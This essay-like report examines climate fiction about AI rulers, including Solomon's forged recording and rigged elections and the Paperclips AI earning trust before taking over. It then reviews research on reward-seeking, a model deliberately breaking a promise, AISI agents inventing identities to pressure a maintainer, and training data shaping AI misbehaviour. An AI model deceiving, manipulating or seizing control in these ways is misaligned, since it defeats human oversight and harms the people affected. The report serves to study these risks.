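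Like the order to lower carbon dioxide, a request to end environmental collapse leaves out people. It also leaves out their consent, and the person asking may notice neither omission. The machine's answer then looks like a scientific finding, although its values came from those omissions.

### Older plans for other people's children

Most of this reasoning is older than computers. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population would always tend to outrun food. In the 1960s and 1970s, when writers such as Paul Ehrlich were predicting famine, governments and foundations tried to lower birth rates, sometimes by force. In India, during the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, officials sterilised about six million men in one year. Many were poor, and officials threatened them with the loss of wages, land or rations.

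Critics' objections to population control apply closely to these machines. Betsy Hartmann, in *Reproductive Rights and Wrongs* (1987), argued that blaming the number of poor people draws attention away from what rich people and their industries consume. The historian Matthew Connelly, in *Fatal Misconception* (2008), traced the population control movement's worst abuses to the belief that experts could know other people's interests better than those people did. Neither was writing about AI, but a superintelligent planner is exactly the expert the movement would have liked to have, and the planner's victims have even less chance of being heard than the movement's did.

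The novels' details strengthen the resemblance. Black Swan reduces the population and also selects for health and intelligence, as eugenicists wanted to. The virus in *After World* sterilizes everyone, as Indian officials sterilized poor people. According to Doctorow, Sen's world had a no-child policy even before the virus, but the authorities exempted her mothers, whose scientific work they considered essential.

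One can reply that Wendig and Urbanski put this thinking in their books to expose it. That defense is easier to make for Wendig. His character who worries about overpopulation soon dies, Black Swan turns out to be the villain, and the heroes of the sequel set out to stop it. But he weakens the point by making the selection work, since the brain trust in Ouray is good at rebuilding. A reader could conclude that Black Swan's project was sensible and only its method was wicked.

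Urbanski is more ambivalent. In *The Big Idea* she writes that she doesn't want humans to disappear and that the book is a thought experiment. The novel is consistent with this, because every official justification sounds hollow beside Sen's loneliness, and a machine designed to process her ends up on her side. But Urbanski also told Knych that the world is "probably better off without us in a lot of ways", and she finds it comforting that the world would carry on. She accepts much of the fourth premise but rejects the conclusion.

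She is least sure about consent. An imaginary textbook in the novel includes the question of whether saving the world should be a choice, or whether it is acceptable to force people to do it. When Imaginize.World asked her about this, she said that force might be the only way, and that individuals, companies and countries would all have to give up some freedom. She meant laws on things like driving, which most governments already pass. She called it "a tough call" and didn't say how much force would be too much.

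## People who vote for a machine ruler: Artificial Wisdom (2024) and its sequel (2026)

In Thomas R. Weaver's thriller *Artificial Wisdom*, set in 2050, the climate is close to collapse, and the nations of the world hold an election in which everybody can vote for a single leader to deal with it. One of the two finalists is an AI, Solomon, which wins. The election would be a very clear case of loss by transfer if Solomon had not cheated.

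### A dictator for the climate

The winner's title is "dictator" or, more politely, "Protector". The Quill to Live's *Artificial Wisdom* (2025) describes the Protector as a sort of climate dictator who would choose the world's course of action. According to Saffer's *Review of "Artificial Wisdom"* (2025), every nation has agreed to give the winner absolute power, and a series of referendums has narrowed the candidates to two. Solomon's opponent is Lawrence Lockwood, a former US president.

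In an interview, Woodbury's *Spotlight* (2024), Weaver says he took the idea from the Roman Republic, which gave one man complete authority in a crisis and expected him to give it back. He adds that "this worked very well right up to when it really didn't". Some of his editors and test readers disliked the idea of an *elected* dictator so much that he briefly considered a milder title.

In Rome, a consul named the dictator, usually for a particular job such as fighting a war, and the dictator had to step down when he finished it, or after about six months at most. This arrangement lasted for roughly three centuries. Then Sulla took the office in 82 BC with no time limit, and Julius Caesar later took it for life. A climate dictator would start out closer to Caesar, and Solomon, unlike Caesar, isn't going to die. Nobody can repair the climate in six months, or even in a lifetime, so a Protector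 could always truthfully say that the emergency wasn't over.

According to Publishers Weekly's *Artificial Wisdom* (2025), Solomon claims to offer the cold, rational leadership that humanity needs to survive. In a holographic speech to the whole world, it promises to replace political corruption with logic and cooperation. It can also point to its record governing the Floating States, whose showpiece is New Carthage, a climate-controlled city at sea. New Carthage works very well, but most of its residents are rich, so its success may be weak evidence that Solomon could govern the world.

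The wisdom in Weaver's title is an intelligent grasp of human nature, which he says is needed to solve the climate crisis without wiping out humanity. He named his AI after the biblical king Solomon. In Solomon's most famous judgment, two women claim the same baby, and he threatens to cut it in half to see which of them will give it up. The trick works because the women believe him. A machine that really understood human nature would be very good at both settling disputes and fooling people.

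### The murder and the recording

Marcus Tully, an investigative journalist in London, lost his pregnant wife in 2040 to the *tabkhir* (Arabic for "evaporation"), a humid heatwave around the Persian Gulf that killed 400 million people. Humid heat is so dangerous because sweat cools the body only if it can evaporate. Once the air is hot and damp enough, even a healthy person resting in the shade dies within hours. (The death toll is about twice the number of people who now live in the countries around the Gulf, so Weaver must have had a larger area in mind.)

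Books That Slay's *Artificial Wisdom Summary, Characters and Themes*, an unsigned guide, gives the fullest account of what follows. An anonymous source tells Tully that the United States caused the disaster while Lockwood was president. Lockwood's government had tried geoengineering, or deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, by moving humid air away from the Gulf of Mexico to end a heatwave at home. This accidentally set off the much worse heatwave on the other side of the world.

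Tully follows the story to New Carthage, where Martha Chandra, the scientist who created Solomon, privately admits that the project existed and says she opposed using it. After a party he wakes up badly poisoned, beside her dead body. Her death looks like suicide at first, but the poison has two ingredients, and somebody had put one in her perfume and the other in the vodka. The murder throws the election into confusion because either candidate might be behind it.

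Tully finds a White House recording in Martha's digital vault. In it, Martha warns that the technology is unsafe, and Lockwood apparently approves it anyway. Livia, Martha's sister and Tully's colleague, then finds an unaltered copy in which Lockwood agrees to wait. Solomon had doctored the first one. Tully and Livia learn this inside a virtual world that feeds directly into their brains, and Solomon blocks the way out. It admits to arranging deaths, hacking the world's financial system and manipulating public opinion to get itself elected. (Books That Slay mentions millions of fake accounts.) Solomon argues that all this was necessary for humanity to survive, and it shows Tully simulations of drowned cities, famine and riots.

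Tully publishes the accusation. Livia wants to expose Solomon instead, but Tully thinks people may need it. Solomon wins, and Tully watches it take the oath of office on a broadcast in Baghdad, promising himself to bring it down once the world is stable.

Penguin Random House (2026), describing the sequel, confirms that Tully released a last-minute report that discredited Lockwood and swung the election. In this version, Tully believes in Solomon at the time and only later learns how ruthless it is, whereas Books That Slay presents him as an accomplice. Books That Slay contradicts itself about Lockwood, who postpones the project in the plot summary but authorises it in the character notes. The forged recording may therefore have accused him of something he eventually did.

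### How the book came about

Weaver, a technology entrepreneur who sold a start-up in 2018, began the novel during the first pandemic lockdown and finished it after three years and fifteen drafts. He published it independently under the name Chainmaker Press, in 2024 by most accounts, though Kirkus Reviews' *Artificial Wisdom* dates the first edition to September 2023. It did well enough that he then sold the rights to Del Rey, an imprint of Penguin Random House. According to Goodreads' *Thomas R. Weaver*, Del Rey in the United States and Bantam in Britain reissued it in 2025 with extra material, including a longer ending. He had outlined a sequel and said that people would have to bribe him with good reviews to see it. Del Rey published the sequel, *Infinite Wisdom*, on 10 November 2026.

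Weaver started with politics and came to the climate later. The Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's election had made him wonder what a capable AI could do to public opinion if a few hundred people in a Russian bot farm could apparently do so much. In his first note, from September 2019, he imagined a polarised civilisation that "puts their fate in an AI leader in a Brexit style referendum". Then he read that countries such as Russia might gain from a warmer world, and he began to doubt that separate nations could ever solve climate change.

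He doesn't recommend the solution in his book. "I'm definitely not saying there should be a global leader," he says in the interview, calling it, in a way, the worst-case scenario. He wanted readers to argue about it. Reviewers disagree about how well he manages this. Publishers Weekly found his worries about AI measured and well informed, while The Quill to Live called the book unsubtle and thought its interesting questions arrived late. Until Solomon confesses, a reader can take the book for a murder mystery with an election in the background, so the questions do arrive late.

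### Why vote for Solomon?

Weaver argues for a world leader by comparing the climate with the ozone layer. Governments could save the ozone layer with one obvious measure, a ban on the CFC gases that were destroying it, but the climate needs many measures at once, some of them painful.

Countries can fail to cut emissions even when they would all gain from doing so. Suppose there are ten equal countries. A country that cuts its emissions pays 3 units of income, and because the cut slows warming everywhere, each of the ten gains 1. A country that acts alone therefore loses 2 units. If all ten act, each pays 3 and gains 10, so each ends up 7 ahead. But a country that does nothing while the other nine act gains 9 and pays nothing. Every government would therefore rather wait for the others, and if they all wait, none of them gains anything. A ruler who can compel all ten to act makes them all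 better off, so even a selfish country might vote for one.

This is a good argument for enforcement, but it doesn't justify a dictator. The CFC treaty also restricted trade with countries that refused to join, which made staying out expensive, and governments could do something similar with carbon. Weaver's voters have presumably watched governments fail to do this for decades.

It also doesn't explain why the ruler should be a machine. Voters have a reason to want one if they worry about whose side a human ruler would take. Like Asimov's benevolent Machines, Solomon has no home country, grandchildren or donors to favour, while Lockwood has all the loyalties of an American president. If he killed 400 million foreigners to cool his own country, he shouldn't control the world's weather. Solomon chose its forgery well, because it gave people real-looking evidence for their best reason to prefer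 a machine. A voter who believed Tully's report and chose Solomon wasn't being stupid.

According to Foreword Reviews' review of *Artificial Wisdom*, people in the novel are so short of solutions that electing a global dictator seems reasonable. A risky ruler can be a sensible choice if the alternative is near-certain ruin, but people who want power have an incentive to exaggerate how certain the ruin is. The media scholar Hanna Morris has written a book on what she calls "apocalyptic authoritarianism", which combines anxiety about the climate with anxiety about the nation. Lowenstein (2025), in *A Q&A with media scholar Hanna E. Morris on her new book*, asks whether some journalists have unwittingly become its tools, whereas Tully serves it knowingly, if Books That Slay is right.

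### Upgrade or Unplug

*Infinite Wisdom* picks up five years later. Solomon seems to be doing its job, since the planet is slowly recovering, but people are suffering under its rules and have turned to sabotage and civil disobedience. The publisher describes Solomon, which campaigned on cold reason, as "disgusted". It offers humanity one last vote, between Upgrade and Unplug. Upgrade would irrevocably merge people with AI to delete the destructive side of human nature. Unplug would disable every chip in the world, including Solomon itself, and return civilisation to a time before computers. A simple majority wins, with no appeal. According to Penguin Australia's *Infinite Wisdom* (2026), people have eighteen days to decide.

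The ballot has no option to keep the chips and dismiss Solomon, which is probably what most people would want. Voters who merely think Solomon governs badly can remove it only by also shutting down every hospital computer and electricity grid, which would kill many people. By wording the question this way, Solomon has made the vote a case of loss by dependence.

It has also restricted the vote to people with a chip. If 30 of every 100 people have refused one and would all vote Unplug to be rid of Solomon, and the other 70 vote 36 to 34 for Upgrade, Solomon wins its majority even though 64 of the 100 wanted Unplug. These numbers are invented, but people who distrust a machine ruler are surely the most likely to refuse a chip.

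If the Upgrade procedure works, it will also change the people who might have regretted it, because everyone will have the character that Solomon chose for them. They may well say they are glad, just as Sledge woke up cheerful after the humanoids operated on his brain.

(There is a more generous reading. The king in the Bible never meant to cut the baby in half, and Solomon's two dreadful options look rather like his. Perhaps it wants to see whether anyone will refuse to choose.)

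After five years, Tully's plan to eventually bring Solomon down looks much weaker. Revealing the truth about the recording would hurt Solomon most, but Tully can't do that without admitting what he published. Solomon sets the date and wording of any new vote and has already shown that it can manipulate one. Martha left a possible counterweight, a second AI named Djinn that she had secretly given to the Caliphate, a closed state in the region the heatwave devastated. But a rival machine is an uncertain safeguard, since Colossus and Guardian were also rivals until their makers let them talk.

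*Infinite Wisdom by Thomas R Weaver* (Lloyd, 2026) includes a line about choices that is apparently from the novel: "They come dressed as freedom and leave you holding the chains." (Lloyd used to be Weaver's assistant and admits to being biased.) The line describes the second vote well. The first vote would have been a real choice between two candidates if voters had known the truth about them.

### Does the vote make it legitimate?

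The voters who chose Solomon were frightened, but that needn't invalidate the election if Solomon didn't create the emergency. A man with a burst appendix can consent to surgery even though he will probably die without it, since the surgeon didn't cause the danger. Thomas Hobbes went much further in *Leviathan* (1651), where he argued that someone who promises a robber money in exchange for his life has to pay unless the law releases him. Hardly anyone would now agree with Hobbes about the robber, but one can reject that claim and still accept that the patient's consent is valid.

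Partial information doesn't invalidate the voters' consent either, because voters never know everything. But their consent is worthless if the candidate kept the rest from them by deceit, as Solomon did. In the same way, a patient's signature is worthless if the surgeon faked the scan, even if the operation happens to do him good.

Solomon could argue that people would have chosen it anyway if they had understood the danger as well as it did, but the forgery suggests that it expected to lose a fair vote. A better argument is that a fair vote was impossible, because Lockwood's adviser had already tried to bribe Tully to suppress another story, and lies were already shaping public opinion before Solomon added its own. Weaver points out that governments routinely manipulate people for their own good, with campaigns about seat belts and smoking, and asks where to draw the line. One difference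 is that seat belts do save lives, anyone can look up the figures, and voters can throw out a government that lied about them. Solomon's accusation against Lockwood was false, or at least rested on false evidence, and by the time anyone could check, Solomon was running the world.

Solomon's defenders might have a stronger case if they didn't rely on consent. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority can be legitimate if people do better by following it than by relying on their own judgment, in matters where they already have good reason to act. People had good reason to stop the climate from collapsing but had failed to do so. If Solomon succeeds, it may have a right to obedience on climate policy however it came to power. The recovery in the sequel supports Solomon's claim, and is better evidence than Black Swan offered for its forecasts.

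But the recovery doesn't show that Solomon's rules had to be so harsh, or that Lockwood would have done worse. Raz also thought that in some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Whether to keep a human character must be one of those matters if anything is. His argument might therefore support Solomon's limits on emissions, but it doesn't support Upgrade.

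Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who approved of dictators in emergencies, would have stopped Solomon even earlier. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he wanted their terms to be very short and impossible to extend, and he said a dictator may suspend laws but can't make new ones. Solomon makes the rules that people are rebelling against, and now proposes to remake the people themselves. Voters in 2050 could have elected a Protector for two years, for example, with a list of permitted powers and a new election at the end run by somebody else. Penguin Australia advertises the book as an impossible choice "between salvation, or freedom" (*Artificial Wisdom*, 2025), but the choice is impossible mainly because nobody in the story seems to have asked for terms like these.

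They could also have consented afterwards. If a patient wakes up after emergency surgery, is told honestly what the surgeon did and agrees to continue the treatment, that partly makes up for the lack of consent at the start. Five years into Solomon's rule would be a reasonable time to ask. But Solomon would have to tell people about the forged recording first, and let them say no without losing their electricity.

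### Carbon Zero and The Sentient Ones

In the novel *Carbon Zero*, a rogue AI threatens society and security. The conservative commentator Hewitt (2026) presents this as one worst-case scenario in the column *What's the Worst AI Could Do?*, whose keywords include cyberattacks, climate change and Antifa.

Brendan Nugent's *The Sentient Ones*, which Chronos Publishing brought out in November 2025, takes place in Britain in 2070, after a rescue that worked. Weaver wrote a cautionary story, about a choice that leads to harm, but Nugent's is a dystopian one, in which the bad order already exists. AI has saved people from the worst of climate change and has gradually moved its robots into societies around the world. Cliftop Publishing's *AI and the price of salvation* (2026) lists what it has concluded along the way, including that stability matters more than liberty and compliance more than consent.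 It punishes people with amputation and lifelong solitary confinement. (Cliftop is hardly neutral, since its head helped to edit and launch the novel.)

Cliftop describes humanity as surrendering its freedoms to the machines that saved it, which sounds like a mixture of transfer and dependence. Nugent calls the story "an exploration of the alignment problem" and insists that it isn't about evil machines or a violent uprising. He describes an AI that is truly committed to saving the planet but lacks empathy and doesn't share human moral values.

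That fits the usual meaning of alignment fairly well. The AI's overriding objective is to stop environmental collapse, and liberty isn't part of it. The amputations are harder to explain, because cutting off someone's hand does nothing for the climate. Presumably the AI punishes people to make them obey, wants obedience because it produces order, and wants order because disorder gets in the way of its climate policy.

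Nugent may be putting too much weight on empathy. The Times, as quoted by Penguin Australia, also describes Solomon as "unrestrained by empathy", but in the first novel Solomon seems to understand human pain and to grieve for Martha, and it still arranges deaths. GAIA's makers deliberately gave it empathy, but it deceived them in every simulation in which they tried to take over gently. Empathy may make a machine less likely to cut off people's hands, but the machine can still be quite sure that it knows better than they do.

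## What AI researchers make of the plot

Unlike most of these writers, Nugent calls his subject the alignment problem. Most of the others wanted to write about people or forests and used a machine to start the plot. Two shorter versions of the story come from people who were mainly interested in the machine. In *Universal Paperclips*, a 2017 browser game by Frank Lantz of New York University, an AI solves global warming as a favour to its owners. In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an AI repairs the oceans but ruins the air.

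### Fifteen points for the climate

In Lantz's game, the player is an AI whose job is to make paperclips. The player starts by clicking a button to make each clip, sells the clips to buy wire and machines that make clips automatically, and soon stops clicking. The owners ration the AI's computing power with a currency called trust. According to one player's notes, also titled *Universal Paperclips*, the AI earns its first point of trust at 3,000 clips, and each later point takes a larger total. A point buys one more processor or one more unit of memory. If the AI runs out of both money and wire, it has to admit failure and beg for another spool, and it loses a point. HackerNoon's *How AI Could Destroy the Universe with Paperclips* calls this fairly realistic, since it is easy to trust a robot while things are going well.

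In the game Universal Paperclips, making paperclips eventually earns the AI trust too slowly, so it looks for other ways to please its supervisors. It can give them large sums of money. It can also earn 10 points of trust by curing cancer, 12 by ending all wars, 15 by permanently solving global warming, and 20 by curing male baldness.

With 100 points, the AI can release the HypnoDrones, flying machines it developed for marketing. Lantz's caption is "A new era of trust". The trust counter then disappears from the screen, along with the money and the customers. The AI takes the Earth apart for wire, sends copies of itself into space, and eventually turns all the matter in the universe into clips.

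In Universal Paperclips, the AI's climate solution works, as far as the player can tell, and its cancer cure lasts until humans are extinct. This differs from most rescue stories, in which the rescue itself does the damage. The AI's owners mistakenly treat these favours as evidence about its character. An AI that cared about people would have fixed the climate, but so would one that cared only about making paperclips and needed the 15 points of trust it earned by doing so. The two would act differently only once they no longer needed their owners, and by then the owners couldn't stop them.

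Lantz took the idea from a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* explains that paperclips suit the purpose because nobody has strong feelings about them. The argument is meant to apply to any AI "designed competently and without malice", whatever its goal. Climate fiction writers choose a goal that readers care about deeply. This makes for better novels, but it also makes readers more likely to blame environmentalism for what the machine does, even though an AI built to make paperclips would have done the same.

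### A quarter of the oxygen

Someone asks Russell's machine to reverse ocean acidification, which happens because seawater absorbs carbon dioxide. The machine invents a catalyst that speeds up a reaction between the sea and the air, and the water recovers. As the book-summary service Aibrary retells it, the reaction also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people suffocate.

(Russell needed a bigger number. With a quarter of the oxygen gone, people on the coast would get about as much of it as people in Bogotá get today, at 2,600 metres. La Paz would be in serious trouble. With half of it gone, even the coast would be like a mountain camp too high for anyone to live in permanently.)

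The point holds despite the arithmetic. Let *x* be the percentage of the acidification that the machine has repaired, and *y* the percentage of today's oxygen that is left. The makers give the machine an objective U(*x*), which depends only on *x*, but what people value, V(*x*, *y*), depends on both.

Suppose the catalyst comes in doses. Each dose repairs half of the remaining acidification and uses up 8 percent of today's oxygen, so there is enough oxygen for twelve doses. Let U(*x*) = *x*, and let V(*x*, *y*) = *x* − (100 − *y*)²/10, so people barely notice the first small loss of oxygen and mind each further loss more.

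| Doses | Acidification repaired, *x* (and U) | Oxygen left, *y* | Value to people, V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 50 | 92 | 43.6 |
| 2 | 75 | 84 | 49.4 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 76 | 29.9 |
| 6 | 98.4 | 52 | −132.0 |
| 12 | 99.98 | 4 | −821.6 |

People would stop after two doses, but the machine continues to the twelfth because every dose raises *x* a little. The last dose improves the oceans by about a fortieth of a percentage point and lowers oxygen by 8 points. The machine counts this as a gain because U does not include oxygen.

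The top of the table is more worrying than the bottom because U and V rise together for the first two doses, so anyone watching would conclude that the machine was doing what people wanted. With a weaker machine that could make only two doses, they would never have had a reason to think otherwise.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a general result about machines whose objective mentions only some of the things people care about. If all those things draw on the same limited resources and the machine settles on a final plan, everything the objective leaves out ends up at the lowest level it can reach. Otherwise, the machine could cut one of the omitted things slightly, use the freed resources for something the objective does mention, and get a higher score, so its plan wouldn't be final.

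Much depends on the assumption that the machine's task and people's needs draw on the same resources. If repairing the oceans took nothing from the air, the machine would have no reason to remove oxygen. But a plan for the whole planet uses land, energy and labour, and so does nearly everything else that people value.

### Asking first

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, blames the danger on what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people define a fixed objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. Under that model, a catastrophe requires only a very capable machine and people who can't specify their preferences completely. He adds that machines don't have to develop their own goals, so no "emergent consciousness" is necessary. By his account, a catastrophe would need neither the signal in *Horizon Zero Dawn* nor the lightning in *Casshan*. He also jokes that people always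 use their third wish to undo the first two, which fits the tale of the monkey's paw.

Stuart Russell wants machines that pursue people's objectives while remaining unsure what these are. Such a machine would treat what people choose, ask for and complain about as information about those objectives. In the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence King Midas Problem*, he says that what people ask for is evidence of what they want but "not ground truth". A machine ordered to fix the oceans would infer that people care about the oceans, but not that they care about nothing else.

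This uncertainty also gives the machine a reason to accept an off switch. Suppose it estimates an 80 percent chance that people will like its plan, making it worth 10 to them, and a 20 percent chance that the plan is a disaster worth −30. If it goes ahead, the average result is 8 − 6 = 2. If it does nothing, the result is 0. If it shows people the plan and lets them switch it off, they will allow a good plan and stop a disastrous one, so the average is 8, the highest of the three.

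A machine gains less from asking people about its plan as it becomes more confident that the plan is good. If it is certain, it gains nothing by asking, and if it also thinks people might stop the plan by mistake, it expects to lose by asking. Solomon and the Crypt are both in this position. Russell's proposal would make a machine defer to people only as long as it thinks they know something that it doesn't.

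### Machines that know what people mean

An obvious objection is that all this describes an older kind of computer. In 2020, 80,000 Hours introduced a podcast interview with Russell by writing that AI lacked common sense and simply did whatever people had asked. Two years later, Russell called machines' understanding of language brittle and often parrot-like. Neither description fits the language models of 2026. If someone asks one of them for the fastest way to lower carbon dioxide, it won't propose starving the northern hemisphere, and if they suggest such a plan themselves, it will explain what is wrong with it. It was trained on an enormous amount of human writing and learned from it that people want to stay alive. On this view, Wiener's warning about machines that grant exactly what you ask for is out of date, and so is the literal-minded planner in half of these stories.

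The objection is right that the AI would understand what people want, but the usual reply is that understanding it isn't the same as wanting it too. A con man, for example, uses his understanding of his victims to take their money. The writer Rob Bensinger summed up this reply in the title of a 2013 essay, "The Genie Knows, But Doesn't Care".

Whether the reply applies to real systems depends on where their goals come from. A modern language model's goals come from training, not from a formula like U(*x*) that someone gives it. The model first learns to predict text. Then, in reinforcement learning, it attempts huge numbers of tasks while an automatic grader scores the results, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. The developers want a model that tries to do good work, but they might get one that tries to get high scores from the grader, and the scores may look the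 same either way.

Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* notes that many people took the paperclip story to be about an AI told to make paperclips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped make the story famous, later said he had meant that people give the AI a sensible goal, but training leaves it with a strange one. The objection does not apply to that version, because the AI can understand its instructions completely. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects the problem with one that economists have studied for decades, in which an employer can pay only for what it can measure and gets workers who understand their job but are good at scoring well on those measures.

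### What the grader wants

In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, published an experiment that comes close to testing the reply directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* examines whether a model does what its developers want or what it believes will get a high score. As with Lantz's AI, nobody can usually tell, because the grader mostly rewards what the developers want. The team therefore changed what the model believed about the grader.

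They did this by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides, memos and meeting transcripts. In one set, the grader prefers code with double quotation marks and OpenAI's leaders prefer single ones. In another, the preferences are reversed. The team trained one copy of the model on each set, then checked which marks each copy used in ordinary programming work. The grader's preference had to conflict with somebody else's because a model trained only on the grader's taste might have treated it as the users' taste too, and followed it to be helpful.

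The models came from four stages in the training of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. These versions had no safety training, so they aren't the ones the public used. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions followed the grader more than earlier ones did when it conflicted with the users, the leaders or a fictional European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those three, the models' preference changed much less during training.

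Because quotation marks are harmless, the team also tested honesty. In this test, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use an editing tool that it needs to finish its programming task. The team gave some copies text saying that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders insist on honesty, and gave others text saying the opposite. An early version of o3 broke its promise 40 percent of the time when the text said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 percent when it said the grader rewarded honesty. A late version broke its promise 87 percent and 9 percent of the time, respectively.

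The late version was already breaking its promise about 87 percent of the time before it was given any of the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. It became honest after learning from the other set that honesty was rewarded. That is encouraging if the grader always rewards honesty and the model always believes that a grader is watching.

In one transcript, which the team admits it picked for effect, the model goes over what the leaders want, works out that the grader will run the tests, and decides to make the promise and break it. It writes, "This is explicit deception," and carries on. The model understands its instructions at least as well as any machine in this report's novels.

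One limit of the experiment is that its main tests all involve programming, where it is unusually clear what a grader will check. On two of the four main sets of tasks, the rise during training was small or uncertain. The method could also fail to distinguish caring about a grader from simply remembering the documents about graders better, though the team looked for this and didn't find it. When they tried the method on models deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the leaders, it usually identified whom the model was trained to please. It had trouble with the model trained to please users, which still leaned towards the grader on three of the four sets.

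### Nineteen incidents

Højmark and colleagues' models broke promises to an imaginary supervisor, and in the same month other models targeted real people. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the government. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test conditions as deliberately permissive, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine test of hacking skills.

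Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 cases of unsanctioned action by two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) describes the worst case, in which agents tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The AI Security Institute knew of no real-world harm.

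AISI had also made mistakes. Cyber Daily reports that the test tasks were faulty and had no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards increasingly transgressive ideas. The testers hadn't told the models not to manipulate people, because they thought alignment training made that instruction unnecessary. The computer in Hayles's "The Ice Warriors" told everyone to wait when it couldn't solve a problem, but these agents responded to a similar problem by taking action.

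AISI's follow-up post in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examines why Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned attack of this kind. The incident is relevant to the objection about understanding, because an agent that invents people to put pressure on a stranger must have some idea of how strangers respond to pressure. A lack of common sense about human beings is therefore an unlikely explanation.

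Cyber Daily quotes AISI as seeing signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours", more severe than it had anticipated. If anything, that is a mild description of inventing people, but the tasks were faulty and safeguards were missing. The incident is therefore evidence of what these models can do under bad conditions, not of how often they do it under normal ones.

### What the writers got right

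The stories are right about the central point, that a machine can pursue something narrower than its makers wanted, and that making it smarter doesn't automatically fix this. They are also right that such a machine might deceive people. GAIA sent its programmers false readings because that helped it protect living things, and Solomon used fake accounts to win an election. The fake identities in AISI's test served a much pettier purpose, but the reasoning seems to have been similar, that lying might get someone out of the way.

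Lantz probably comes closest to how real AI systems behave. His AI is helpful only as long as helping benefits it, which is roughly how the late version of o3 treated honesty.

Neither study found any hatred of human beings, so neither supports the portrayal of BK-1 and his army. Yudkowsky's best-known line on the subject, which LessWrong Wiki quotes, is that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you". The real models were working to finish a programming exercise, and their behaviour involved nothing like a judgement on humanity.

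They also had no great cause, and this is a problem for the more sympathetic stories. The Crypt has a vision of a gentle species, and Black Swan thinks it is preventing extinction. A reader can argue with machines like these because they have reasons. A model that breaks a promise to pass a test has only a very small reason, and there isn't much in it to argue with. A real climate planner that went wrong might turn out to care about its evaluation more than about the planet. It could report falling emissions and quietly adjust the sensors. (Højmark and colleagues tried something like this on a small scale. In another of their tests the model had to falsify regulatory reports to succeed, and again the late version was much more willing when it thought the grader would approve.)

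There is also no sign of a single machine that runs the world, like the World Computer or Colossus. AISI found several agents, built by two rival companies, misbehaving in different ways during the same test, and a human security team noticed. Such agents may be easier to contain than Colossus because no one agent controls very much, but they may also be harder to contain because there is no single machine to switch off.

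The two studies examine something like loss by seizure, on a tiny scale. They offer no evidence on loss by transfer or loss by dependence, which take years and involve a whole society. Russell does worry about dependence, the kind of loss that Clent's staff at Britannicus Base illustrate. In *If We Succeed* he describes people growing feeble as machines take over the running of civilisation, citing E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909). He thinks this might happen even if well-designed machines offered to step back, because exertion is tiring and people would ask for a little more help than is good for them.

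### Stories as training text

Language models learn from text that includes science fiction. A model trained on thousands of stories in which an AI turns on people may have learned that AIs behave this way. If so, the writers in this report have contributed in a small way to the danger they were warning about. Researchers call this effect self-fulfilling misalignment.

Anthropic researchers tested a narrow version of this idea in January 2025, in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They trained some models on invented documents about how Claude, the company's AI, cheats to get high scores, and others on documents about how it doesn't. The documents discussed cheating but included no worked examples to copy. Models trained on the first set flattered users more and sometimes reasoned deceptively, and a few tampered with the tests they were supposed to pass.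 The further training that companies normally give their models removed the worst of this behavior. In another experiment that year, Samuel Marks and colleagues taught a model what the programs that score AI answers supposedly reward, and it began to tailor its answers to match. Højmark and colleagues cite that experiment as a forerunner of their own.

The largest study so far appeared in 2026. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, built four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. This is small by current standards. The models differed only in what they read about AI:

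- The ordinary model read a large sample of the web as it was.
- The filtered model read the same kind of text without most of the discussion of AI, and without fictional villains such as HAL 9000.
- A third model read the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents in which AIs behave badly, about 1 percent of the total.
- A fourth model read the ordinary text plus a similar number of documents in which AIs face the same temptations and behave well.

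The team then asked each model thousands of questions about difficult situations, each with one good and one bad course of action. In one, the model has to design its successor and can secretly make that successor loyal to it. The invented documents covered the situations in about two thirds of the questions. The team left the rest out of the documents to see whether the effect would spread to situations the models hadn't read about.

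| What the model read | Bad choices, situations in the documents | Bad choices, new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text without most AI discussion | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

What people write about AI clearly affected the model's choices, and examples of AIs behaving well had a far larger effect than examples of AIs misbehaving. The bad examples raised the rate of bad choices by 6 points on questions that matched the documents and had no effect on other questions. Each question had only two answers, so random guessing would produce a bad choice half the time. The ordinary model wasn't much better than chance, and training it on documents about misbehaving AIs brought it to about that level.

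The team then gave all four models the same further training in following instructions and being safe. When the team also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good examples chose badly 9 percent of the time and the ordinary one 34 percent. The model with the bad examples did slightly better than the ordinary one. The team suggests that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that represents it clearly. However, adding the bad examples late in training did leave some lasting harm.

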